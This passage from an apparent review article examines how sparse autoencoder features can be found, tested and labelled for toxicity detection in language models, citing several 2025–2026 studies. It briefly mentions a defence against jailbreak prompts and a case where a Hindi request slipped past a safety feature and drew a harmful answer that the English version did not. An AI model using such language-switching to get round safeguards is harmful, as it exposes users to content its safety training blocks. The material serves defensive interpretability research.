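At each layer, they ranked all features by frequency difference and kept the top 1, 2, 5 or 10. They then flagged a new text as toxic if any of these features had an activation above zero on any token.

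The classifier has no weights to train, and nobody has to read the features' labels. Anyone can trace a flagged text to the feature and token that triggered the flag.

At the best layer, F1 was above 0.90 in both models. The best layers were in a fairly narrow band from the middle of the model towards the end. Using more than a few features helped little. One likely reason is that false alarms accumulate when any feature can trigger a flag. Ten features that each fire independently on 2% of clean texts would together flag 18% of them.

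An F1 of 0.90 is a strong result for such a simple method, but the score is high partly because half of the test texts are toxic. Flagging every text as toxic would already give an F1 of 0.67. If precision and recall were both 0.90 on the test set, the classifier would flag 10% of clean texts. On a website where 5% of comments are toxic, about two out of three flagged comments would be harmless. Such a detector could select comments for a moderator to read, but it would make too many mistakes to delete them automatically.

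Reporting the best layer also makes the result slightly optimistic, because the team identified that layer from its performance on the test texts. They therefore tried choosing it in advance. For each layer $\ell$, they took the highest frequency difference that any feature reached on the search data, and chose the layer where this was largest:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell}\; \max_i\; \Delta p_i^{(\ell)}$$

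The layer chosen this way was usually the best or very close to it, in both models and in the four languages the team plotted. The rule requires an SAE for every layer and running the search texts through each one, but it avoids testing a classifier at every layer. Because the rule uses only each layer's best feature, it could rank a layer too low when toxicity is spread across several narrower features.

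The team also combined layers by taking the best feature from each of several high-scoring layers. A text counted as toxic if any of these features fired. This helped most where no single layer had a strong feature, which happened mainly in some of the other languages they tested.

### Chance findings

An SAE has so many features that some will activate differently on toxic and clean text by chance. If a researcher tests 65,536 features that have nothing to do with toxicity and accepts any difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, about 3,300 of them will pass.

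Whether chance could explain a feature's score depends on the size of the score and the amount of text. With 2,000 texts in each set, even the highest-scoring of 65,536 unrelated features is very unlikely to reach a frequency difference of 0.07, so chance cannot explain a value like feature A's 0.58. With only 20 texts in each set, about one in a thousand unrelated features that fire on half of all texts would reach 0.50.

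Rare features are harder to judge. If an unrelated feature fires on exactly five texts in a balanced collection, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all five are toxic. Among 10,000 such features, about 300 would appear to have perfect precision. Ranking by precision, or by the ratio of firing frequencies, would put these 300 at the top of the list alongside genuine features like C. Ranking by the difference in firing frequencies keeps them out, but only by giving low scores to all rare features. A significance test can distinguish these chance matches from features like C, because an unrelated feature is extremely unlikely to fire on 60 texts that are all toxic.

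In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used a statistical test to find features that change when the same request appears in a different context. The test is part of their defence against prompts that get around a model's safety training, and it could be adapted to compare toxic and clean text.

For each matched pair, they located the words of the request in both versions, averaged each feature's activation over those words only, and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a difference $d_i^{(j)}$ for feature $i$ and pair $j$. Since the words are the same in both versions, neither the topic nor the length of the request can cause the difference.

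Assogba and colleagues then discarded features whose difference was non-zero in more than 95% of pairs, because such a common change probably comes from the format of the data. They tested each remaining feature with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, once for increases and once for decreases. The test leaves out pairs with no difference, ranks the others by the size of the difference, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If the change of context doesn't affect the feature, the two sums should be similar. The test doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed, which is useful because SAE activations rarely are.

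To deal with the number of tests, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It then accepts the $k$ features with the smallest p-values. With $q = 0.05$, at most about 5% of the accepted features should be false findings on average. The p-value cut-off rises with the number of features accepted. With 65,536 features tested, the cut-off is about 0.0000008 if only one is accepted and about 0.0008 if 1,000 are.

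Finally, they ranked the accepted features by the size of the typical change relative to its spread:

$$R_i = \frac{|\text{median}(d_i)|}{\text{std}(d_i) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The median keeps a few extreme pairs from distorting the ranking, but it can underrate rare features. If a feature's activation stays the same in more than half of the pairs, the median is zero and so is the score. A feature like C could therefore pass the significance test and still rank last.

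Assogba and colleagues tested which parts of the procedure mattered by removing them and steering Llama-3.1-8B with the resulting features. When they compared whole prompts instead of matched words, the model lost more of its general ability for the same gain in safety. When they kept the matching but ranked features only by the size of the mean difference, the trade-off also became much worse. When they removed both parts, the steered model's fluency and its score on a general knowledge test collapsed.

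These experiments are good evidence that careful selection matters for steering, but they cover only one model, the one on which the full method had its largest advantage over steering without an SAE. They also replace the significance test and the ranking formula together, so they don't show how much each contributed. The Wilcoxon test treats the 2,020 training pairs as independent, but they came from only 404 requests, each used in five contexts, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

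*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a different technique, knockoffs, to control false findings. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature that has similar statistical properties but no connection of its own to the label, and keeps the feature only if it predicts the label clearly better than its copy. On a sentiment task, only 25% of the 512 most strongly active features passed. A relevant feature can still fail if it largely duplicates another, because knockoffs test whether a feature adds information beyond the others. Feature splitting makes such duplication likely.

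A feature that passes these tests differs consistently between the two sets, but the difference may be unrelated to the concept the researchers had in mind. The top 25 features that Assogba and colleagues selected for Llama include one with a label about freedom of speech, which might be relevant, but others have labels about music artists, health-conscious drinks and Java classes. Either these labels are poor or the features respond to something incidental, and significance tests cannot show which.

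### What goes into the clean set

Contrastive scores pick out features that respond to any difference between the two sets, so the clean set matters as much as the toxic one. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) gives an example from a task of telling ChatGPT's writing from people's. One feature reached an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A linear classifier trained on the same dataset was also most active on punctuation, so the fault was in the data.

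More data and stricter significance tests don't help with this problem, because the difference in punctuation was real and not due to chance. Testing on held-out texts from the same collection doesn't reveal it either, because they have the same pattern. *Qwen-Scope* took its English test texts from the same collection as its search texts, so its F1 doesn't measure how well the chosen features would work on comments from elsewhere.

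For toxicity, different clean sets should favour different features:

| Clean set | Features likely to score highly |
|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia articles | Insults, but also slang, informal spelling and addressing the reader as "you" |
| Ordinary comments from the same website | Insults and profanity, along with the topics that people argue about |
| Comments that include friendly swearing and harmless mentions of minority groups | Hostility, more than swear words or the names of groups |
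| Polite rewrites of the toxic texts | Offensive wording, because the topic and often the opinion stay the same |

If the clean set contains few harmless mentions of gay people or Muslims, for example, a feature for the group's name can get a high score only because abusive comments mention the group more often. A detector built on that feature would wrongly flag harmless comments that mention the group, as Perspective does. Adding harmless sentences about the group to the clean set lowers the feature's score.

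Close matching removes such accidental differences, but it can also remove differences the researchers wanted to find. A polite rewrite of a racist comment may drop a slur but keep the hostile claim. A feature that responds to the claim would then fire on both versions and score near zero, while a feature for the slur would score high. Polite rewrites therefore work well for finding features related to offensive language but poorly for finding features related to prejudice.

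Eshraghi and colleagues used matched neutral texts as their clean set, but they still list the choice of texts as a limitation of their method. Researchers can guard against a poor choice by scoring each feature against several clean sets and keeping only its lowest score. A feature for informal writing might score well against encyclopaedia articles but would score poorly against ordinary comments. Using several sets takes little extra computation, since each added set needs only one more pass through the model. But it can also reject useful features. A profanity feature would score poorly against friendly swearing, even if the researchers wanted to reduce profanity. They therefore have to decide what they mean by toxicity before they choose the clean sets.

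## What do larger and multilingual datasets add?

Comparing toxic and clean text can only find features that fire on those texts. Two thousand toxic comments contain much more variety than a list of swear words, but they leave out rare insults and most of the world's languages. Researchers can add more labelled comments of the same kind, cover more languages and kinds of toxicity, or train the SAE on more text.

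Adding more comments of the same kind hardly improves a detector's average score, although it can reveal rare features. Adding comments in another language greatly improves detection in that language. Training an SAE on more text makes its features more reproducible, but two SAEs for the same model can still contain largely different features. Researchers therefore can't reuse one SAE's list of toxicity features for another.

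### Searching a large collection of text

In a large search, researchers run each text through the model once, read the residual stream at every layer of interest and pass it through that layer's SAE. For each token, they store only the indices and activations of the active features. They can then compute any contrastive score without running the model again.

Unlabelled text is enough at this stage to show how common each feature is, which texts activate it most strongly and which features never fire. Researchers need labels to rank features by toxicity, but they can add them later or try several clean sets on the same stored activations.

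Suppose a researcher searches one million comments with an average of 50 tokens each, using the *Qwen-Scope* SAEs for Qwen3-8B. The model has 36 layers, and the sparser of its two sets of SAEs keeps 50 features active per token. The number of activations to store is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 50 \times 36 \times 50 = 90 \text{ billion}$$

The nonzero activations take up 360 gigabytes, with two bytes for each index and two for each value. Storing the zeros as well would take about 236 terabytes, because each SAE has 65,536 features. A researcher who needs only firing frequencies can keep two running counts per feature, one for toxic texts and one for clean texts. These counts fit in about 19 megabytes for all 36 layers, but any change to the labels or the pooling requires a new run.

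Processing a million comments also takes little computing time. Encoding all 36 layers takes slightly more multiplications per token than running the model, so the SAEs roughly double the computation. A modern data-centre GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations per second would finish in about two and a half hours. Labelling the comments by hand would take much longer, almost 2,800 hours for one person at ten seconds per comment. An automatic detector would be faster, but its labelling errors would affect the search.

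### More labelled texts of the same kind

The Qwen Team tested how many labelled texts their search needs. With 10% of the original data, or about 200 toxic texts per language instead of 2,000, the classifier kept about 99% of its performance in both models. As they added data, the selected features quickly became similar to those from the full search. This is useful for building a working detector, because one person can label a few hundred texts in an afternoon.

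However, the 99% figure is weak evidence about rare features. It is an average over 13 languages, so a drop of 0.05 in one language's F1 would lower the average by only 0.004. The team also picked the best layer separately for each amount of data, which can hide a decline at any particular layer.

More importantly, the classifier's ranking favours common features. A feature that fires on one toxic text in a thousand can raise recall by at most 0.001. The test set for each language has 500 toxic texts, so such a feature has a 61% chance of firing on none of them.

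The search data has the same problem. If a feature fires on a share $p$ of toxic texts, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ toxic texts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.001$, the chance is 18% with 200 texts and 86% with 2,000. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 texts, and a 99% chance about 4,600.

The feature could easily fire on a single toxic text by chance. With 65,536 features to test, a researcher would want to see it fire on about 21 toxic texts and no clean ones. That takes about 21,000 toxic texts on average. If 5% of a website's comments are toxic, the researcher would have to collect about 420,000 comments to get that many.

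Another approach is to write texts for a rare feature instead of looking for them in existing data. In an experiment on harmful requests, the Qwen Team started with features whose written descriptions a language model had judged relevant to safety. Another model wrote requests to fit each description, and the team kept only those that activated the intended feature. The resulting texts activated 99.74% of the target features. The same number of texts from an existing safety dataset, or of texts generated without specific targets, left many of the features inactive.

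The 99.74% is high partly because the team discarded any request that failed to activate its target. The method also relies on feature descriptions, so it would never target a toxicity feature whose description was misleading. But the added texts were useful for training. After fine-tuning on 4,000 real safety examples and 4,000 targeted ones, Qwen3-8B correctly refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones 77.75% of the time, compared with 72% when 4,000 untargeted examples replaced the targeted ones. This suggests that features missing from ordinary samples can affect a model's behavior even if they barely change a detector's average score.

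### More languages and more kinds of toxicity

The Qwen Team ran the search separately in 13 languages, including English, Russian, Hindi, Japanese, Amharic and Tatar, with the same number of texts in each. They compared the languages' lists of the ten highest-ranked features using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share five features have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33.

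The overlap was highest among European languages and much lower between distant ones. It peaked in the middle layers and was somewhat higher in the larger model. Two lists of ten features drawn at random from 65,536 would almost never share one, so the overlap is good evidence that some features respond to toxic text in several languages.

The team then used the English features as detectors in the other languages without searching again. The features worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French. They were much less reliable in Arabic and Chinese, and especially in Amharic. The features transferred better in the larger model, where the best layers were also deeper.

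Combining the best features from several layers, each found in the test language, improved the results most in the harder languages. The team reported the best combination for each language, so a combination chosen in advance would probably help less.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* gives exact figures for five languages. Its texts come from the same multilingual toxicity collection that the Qwen Team used, so the two studies share any flaws in the data. The researchers used Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version, with SAEs at layers 9, 20 and 31. They summed each feature's activations over all the tokens in a text, then recorded only whether the sum exceeded 1. Several weak activations can therefore pass the threshold together even if none would alone.

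They trained a logistic regression classifier, which gives each feature a weight, on all the features of an SAE rather than a few selected in advance. The training texts were either in the test language or in English. The table gives the results for the base model and the Jaccard overlap between the 20 most important features in each language and those in English.

| Test language | F1, trained on the same language | F1, trained on English | Overlap with English features |
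|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.97 | – | – |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| German | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Chinese | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.06 |

Training on the test language was better in every case. The English classifier lost 0.09 F1 in Russian and 0.26 in Chinese, where its F1 of 0.59 was not far above the 0.50 expected from random guessing on balanced data. Russian and English shared about eight of their top 20 features (an overlap of 0.24), while Chinese and English shared about two. The instruction-tuned model gave similar results, with slightly better transfer.

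The Qwen Team attribute the decline in transfer to linguistic distance, but these figures suggest that other factors matter too. German is more closely related to English than Russian is, yet the English classifier did much worse in German. Translating the texts into English before classifying them changed F1 by no more than 0.003 in the base model. If unfamiliar words were the main problem, translation should have helped. Translation may have softened the insults, or the collection may contain different kinds of toxicity in different languages. In the second case, some of the apparent language gap would also appear between two English datasets with different labelling rules.

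The gap between same-language and English training stayed about the same as the amount of training data varied from 10% to 100%, so more English data doesn't make up for a lack of data in the target language. Since a few hundred labelled texts are enough to find the most common toxicity features, a team with a limited budget would do better to label a small set in each language than a very large one in English.

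Researchers should also search each language's dataset separately. Suppose a feature fires on every toxic Amharic text and on nothing else. In an Amharic search, its frequency difference would be 1.0, the highest possible. If the researchers merged 13 equally large language sets, that difference would fall to 1/13, or about 0.08, and common but imprecise features could easily outrank it. The same applies to kinds of toxicity, so a search for threats needs its own set of threatening texts.

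Each language also needs a suitable clean set. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that methods that work in English routinely do worse in languages with few resources or complex word forms. It also warns that current methods of reducing toxicity can suppress legitimate dialect, mixed-language writing and expressions of identity. A clean set of only formal writing would make such suppression more likely.

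### More training data for the SAE

Labelled text can reveal only features that the SAE has already learned. If the SAE was trained on almost no Amharic text, it may not have a feature for Amharic insults, and a larger dataset of toxic Amharic text would not create one.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) tested how the training language affects SAEs. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the researchers trained one set of SAEs on English Wikipedia and another on multilingual Wikipedia. Both sets had the same design and used 2.1 billion tokens, so only the mix of languages differed. They then steered the models to answer in a chosen language. In Gemma, the multilingual SAEs gave better control over the language and better output on every reported measure. The gains in Llama were smaller. The experiment did not involve toxicity, but it shows that the choice of training text can affect how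 useful an SAE is outside English, even when the amount of text stays the same.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with versions trained on 500 million. The comparison covered three language models and four types of SAE.

By some measures, SAEs trained on less data did nearly as well. One test replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how well the model still predicts the next token, where a score of 1 means as well as before. For Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK, cutting the training data from 500 million tokens to 5 million lowered the score by only 0.007 on average. Other measures, such as how well a single feature identifies a given concept, did not improve consistently with more data.

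To find out whether the SAEs contained the same features, Ghosh and colleagues paired each feature in the SAE trained on less data with one in the SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They did this twice, once comparing encoder directions and once comparing decoder vectors, each time choosing the pairs that maximized total similarity. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

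| Model and SAE type | 5 million tokens | 25 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

*Share of features that also appear in the SAE trained on 500 million tokens.*

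Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct a model's activations almost equally well while sharing only a small minority of their features. The figures are much higher under a looser definition, which counts a match when the encoder and decoder comparisons give the same partner for a feature. In the Gemma BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million tokens, 83% of features met this definition, but features matched this way can still represent different things. In one pair, a feature for medical words was matched with a feature that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

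The shares kept rising up to 50 million tokens, and the study doesn't show whether features stabilize beyond 500 million. According to Alibaba Cloud, the Qwen Team trained the *Qwen-Scope* SAEs on about 500 million tokens. That is a typical amount, but another training run might not produce the same toxicity features.

Differences remain even when the amount of data is the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU ones, which fits the lower figures for BatchTopK in the table.

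Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare words or spelling patterns. So a broad feature for insults may reappear in a new SAE, but a feature for one uncommon slur probably won't. None of these studies measured the stability of toxicity features specifically.

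Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features lie in low-dimensional subspaces that reappear across SAEs. A low-dimensional subspace consists of all combinations of a small set of directions. Two SAEs can cover the same subspace but divide it into different features. A new SAE could therefore still capture information about rare slurs even if none of its features matches the old one.

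The simplest way to reuse a list of toxicity features is to keep the labelled texts and repeat the search on each new SAE. The search takes little computing, and a few hundred texts are enough to find the common features. The decoder vectors are also worth saving, because a researcher can use them to steer the same model without the original SAE, or compare them with those of a new SAE to look for matches. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicitly checking whether features are reproducible when the work depends on individual ones. For toxicity features, a researcher could run the same search on SAEs trained with different random seeds and see which kinds of toxic text every resulting list detects.

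## Can language models label the features reliably?

A contrastive search produces a list of feature numbers, but researchers still have to find out what each feature responds to, and repeat this for every new SAE. Language models can do much of this work by reading texts that activate a feature and writing a short description of them. Researchers can also look for toxicity features by searching these descriptions for mentions of insults or threats, without needing toxic texts of their own.

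Automated labels are accurate enough to sort and shortlist features, but a single label is weak evidence of what its feature represents. In the largest safety study, labels from the best of three language models predicted activations with an average correlation of only 0.33. Even when a label fits every text that activates a feature, the feature can fail to activate on other texts that fit the label.

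### From activating texts to a label

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model and its SAE and save passages on which the feature fires.
2. They show a sample of these passages to a language model, called the explainer, and ask for a short description of what the passages have in common.
3. They give the description to a second model, the scorer, and test whether it can predict where the feature fires in new passages.
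4. They search the descriptions for toxicity by keyword, or ask a judge model to rate each one.

A label is typically 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). EleutherAI's version of the second step puts special marks around the activating tokens to identify them for the explainer. Adding more information, such as the strength of each activation or the tokens that the decoder vector promotes, did little to improve the labels. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made it focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer descriptions.

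In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) label features without using activating texts. They insert a feature's decoder vector into a language model and fine-tune the model's later layers to describe it in words. The trained model can label features it was not trained on, including features from other SAEs. This could help with rare slurs, for which a text collection may contain few examples. Researchers still need texts to test the labels.

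Searching the labels by keyword is quick but crude. On Neuronpedia, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave one feature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the single-word label "toxic", which could mean abusive comments, poisonous chemicals or bad debts. A search for "toxic" would return this feature whichever meaning is correct. The page lists no activating texts, and the tokens the decoder vector promotes most, which include "Interview" and "bedside", don't make the meaning clear.

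### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the scorer reads the label and a passage and predicts the feature's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Simulation checks both where a feature fires and how strongly, but it can score broad labels too highly. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Given the label "the word *stop*", the scorer would predict that the feature fires on every "stop" and could still get a high correlation, especially if most of the test passages came from texts that activate the feature.

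In detection, the scorer uses the label to predict only whether the feature fires somewhere in a passage. EleutherAI tested each label on 50 activating passages, spread evenly from weak to strong activations, and 20 random passages in which the feature did not fire. The scorer can pass this test for the wrong reason. For example, if a feature fires on the name of a minority group and most of the activating passages also insult that group, the label "insults" will score well.

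Fuzzing is meant to catch such mistakes. The scorer sees activating passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In the minority group example, the marks would be on the group's name, not the insult. For each feature, EleutherAI marked 50 passages correctly and 20 incorrectly. Its scorer failed to recognise the incorrect marks, even though they were on random tokens. Fuzzing also uses only passages that activate the feature, so it can't show that a label covers many texts that don't activate it.

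EleutherAI's cost estimates from July 2024 show why researchers look for alternatives to simulation:

| Step | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the labels | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing on five passages | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation on five passages | $4,700 | $96,000 |

*Cost per million features.*

Prices have changed since then, but the large gap comes from prompt length, which was about 24,000 tokens for simulation and under 800 for detection. At the GPT-4o mini prices, labelling all 425,984 features in the narrow SAEs for Gemma-2-2B would cost about $70. A person spending a minute on each feature would need 7,100 hours. Testing every label on 70 passages would add about $750 with detection or about $28,000 with simulation.

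Detection and fuzzing take less compute than simulation, but they are an imperfect substitute for it. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores, so a label can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Safe-SAIL

The largest set of labelled safety features comes from *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). It covers 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence or terror, taken from SAEs on five layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model.

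Weng and colleagues built 10,000 pairs of queries meant to differ only in one sensitive concept. A language model rewrote each query to remove the concept while changing as little else as possible. In a description of a shooting game, for example, "terrorist organizations" became "enemy forces".

They used the pairs to choose features before writing any labels, keeping those with precision above 0.75 and recall above 0.2. A feature therefore had to fire on more than a fifth of the original queries for a concept, and on more than three times as many original queries as rewritten ones. The recall threshold is low because a single feature usually covers only part of a concept. It would still exclude a feature for one rare slur unless that slur appeared in more than a fifth of the queries in its category.

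The filter also depends on how closely the pairs match. One query in the insult category contains two masked words and "stupid", and its rewrite is "What is the problem with your behavior?" The rewrite removes the offensive words, the insult and the angry tone, so a feature that responds to any one of these would pass the filter. Only the later labeling step could show which one it responds to.

Weng and colleagues also used the pairs to choose an SAE. They compared SAEs that differed in $K$, the number of features kept active per token, by counting the features that fired on the original query but not on its rewrite in more than a quarter of the pairs. With $K=200$, the SAE had 406 such features and eventually yielded 1,160 labelled ones. With $K=1{,}000$ it had 25 and yielded 264, and with $K=2{,}000$ it had three and yielded none. The $K=2{,}000$ SAE reconstructed the model's activations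 most accurately, so reconstruction quality was a poor guide to how many safety features an SAE contained.

To label the features, they collected activations on 200,000 queries, a quarter of them risky, and showed the explainer examples from every level of activation. They then tested the labels with a simulation in which the scorer divides a query into eight segments and predicts whether the feature fires in each, rather than predicting a value for every token. This cut the number of generated tokens by about 55%. Across features, the scores had a correlation of 0.8 with those from token-level simulation.

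That is close enough to compare explainers or remove the worst labels, but less dependable for judging any one label. The test also counts a whole segment as active if the feature fires anywhere in it, so it can't show whether a label identifies a slur or the words next to it.

### What a score of 0.3 means

Weng and colleagues compared three explainers:

| Explainer | Average correlation | Labels scoring above 0.2 |
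|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.29 | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.19 | 43% |

They treat labels that score above 0.2 as describing behaviour that people can interpret. But if the score is read as correlations usually are, 0.33 means the predictions account for only about 11% of the variation in activations.

A correlation score near 0.3 can come from a label that is far too broad or one that is far too narrow. Suppose a feature fires equally strongly on 10 of 1,000 tokens. If the label leads the scorer to mark 100 tokens, including all 10 correct ones, the correlation is 0.30. If a different label leads it to mark just one token, and that token is correct, the correlation is 0.31. A similar score can also come from a good label that the scorer applied badly, or from predictions that identified the right tokens but got the activation strengths wrong.

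Labels with scores at this level are useful for finding features worth examining, but a label that mentions insults is not enough reason to steer with that feature. All three explainers date from early 2025, so current models may well write better labels, but this comparison can't show how much better.

The 1,758 features also cover more than toxicity. Insults are one category in the violence domain, which also includes reports of crimes. The pornography domain includes features for the names and web addresses of adult sites, and the politics domain includes material about religious sects. Much of this is sensitive but not rude or hateful. Researchers looking for toxicity features could reuse the method and some of the labels, but they would need their own pairs for insults, threats and attacks on groups.

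### Why a plausible label can be wrong

Language models that label features often receive only the passages that activate a feature most strongly. If the top 20 passages for a feature all contain the same slur, while dozens of milder insults activate it weakly, a model that receives only those 20 will label it as a feature for that slur. EleutherAI found that, for features in general, labels based on the top examples were too narrow, and labels based on examples from the whole activation range predicted weaker activations better.

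Labels can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, because it responds to the programming language Dart. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs, but it fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. If that label were corrected to include "hates", a keyword search for hate speech would wrongly match it.

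Standard detection tests are poor at catching overly broad labels for toxicity features. For example, a feature that fires on a single slur might be labeled "offensive language". The activating passages all contain the slur, so they fit the label. The random passages come from ordinary text and rarely contain offensive language, so the scorer correctly predicts that the feature does not fire on them. The label gets a nearly perfect score although it is wrong about almost every other offensive word.

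Exposing the mistake requires passages that contain other offensive words but don't activate the feature. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for such counterexamples by selecting sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They report that these sentences reveal biases in existing labelling methods. They also divide each label into components, so that it can list several separate patterns, and revise it step by step with a tree search over alternatives. Both changes improved the labels.

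*SAGE* (2025) also labels features over repeated rounds instead of in a single attempt. An automated agent proposes several explanations for a feature, tests them on the SAE and refines them based on the results. This suits features that respond to more than one pattern, such as one that fires on both insults and football chants. The method needs more requests per feature, so it makes most sense for a short list of candidates.

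A high automated interpretability score shows that a label predicts when a feature fires, but it is weak evidence that the SAE has learned a concept the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with baselines in which some parts stay random. The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.90.

### Features that stay silent

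One direct way to test a label is to have a language model write new texts that fit it, then check whether they activate the feature in the SAE. When EleutherAI tried this with 300 labels, a significant fraction did not yield texts that activated the feature. In these cases, the label may be wrong, the model may have written texts that don't fit it, or the label may correctly describe the texts that activate the feature but also fit many that don't.

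Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, isolated the last possibility by leaving out the label. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate it and asked for 10 new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts on which it fires:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{new texts that activate the feature}}{\text{all new texts}}$$

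The researchers first tried including automated labels in the prompt, but this made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After inspecting samples, they concluded that the labels were sometimes too general.

Their main test used an SAE with about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9 were also sensitive, but 82 of them (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts they should have covered, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

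Most of these misses were not the writer's fault. People compared 62 texts that had failed to activate the intended feature with passages that had activated it, without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the activating passages as indistinguishable from the examples. Only one failed text seemed unrelated.

The 6% figure may understate the problem for toxicity. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that stopped firing on shortened passages, which made up 79% of those they sampled from this SAE. A feature for veiled threats might need a long context to fire, which would have excluded it. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

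In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested features on paraphrases instead of new texts. In TopK SAEs for GPT-2, common features almost always still activated after the text was paraphrased. Rare features did so 65% of the time in a small SAE and 58.5% of the time in one four times as wide that also kept more features active.

Huang and colleagues varied the width and $K$ independently to separate their effects. Raising $K$ from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features by about 15 percentage points, while width made little difference. Rare features often barely make the top $K$, so a small wording change can let other features replace them. Among active features closest to the cutoff, 94% of activations disappeared under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% among those farthest from it. Adding a training objective that keeps active features ranked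 above their closest competitors after a paraphrase raised rare-feature sensitivity by almost nine points.

The two studies' results conflict on width and on whether more active features per token help or harm. The studies used different types of SAE and different tests, so neither result gives a rule for all SAEs. Huang and colleagues defined rare features as those active in 0.5% to 5% of cases, but the GPT-2 profanity feature that Goyal and colleagues kept is far rarer. A profanity feature should stop firing if a paraphrase replaces a swear word with a polite one, so not firing after a paraphrase isn't always a fault in such features.

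A feature can also fail to activate when a request is translated into another language. Weng and colleagues found that a feature labelled as relating to sexual exploitation and human trafficking had an activation of 0.62 on an English request about child trafficking and zero on a Hindi version. The model refused the English request but gave a harmful answer to the Hindi one. A researcher could not have learned from the label that the feature could miss the concept in Hindi. Researchers who want to use a feature as a detector therefore need to measure its recall on labelled toxic text in every relevant language, even if its label scores well.

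### Filtering before labelling

Labelling only features that pass a cheap filter saves money, but the main benefit is fewer false positives. Suppose 100 of an SAE's 65,536 features concern toxicity, and a judge model accepts 90% of them but also 1% of the others. If it judges every feature, it accepts 90 correct ones and about 654 wrong ones. If a contrastive filter first reduces the list to 500 candidates, 80 of which concern toxicity, the judge accepts 72 correct features and about four wrong ones.

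That estimate is optimistic, because features that pass the filter are harder to judge. They all fire more often on toxic text, even those that respond to slang or to the names of targeted groups. If the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the non-toxicity features that pass, the final list has 72 correct features and 42 wrong ones. This is still far better than judging the whole SAE, but the filter also removes 20 toxicity features that no later step can recover.

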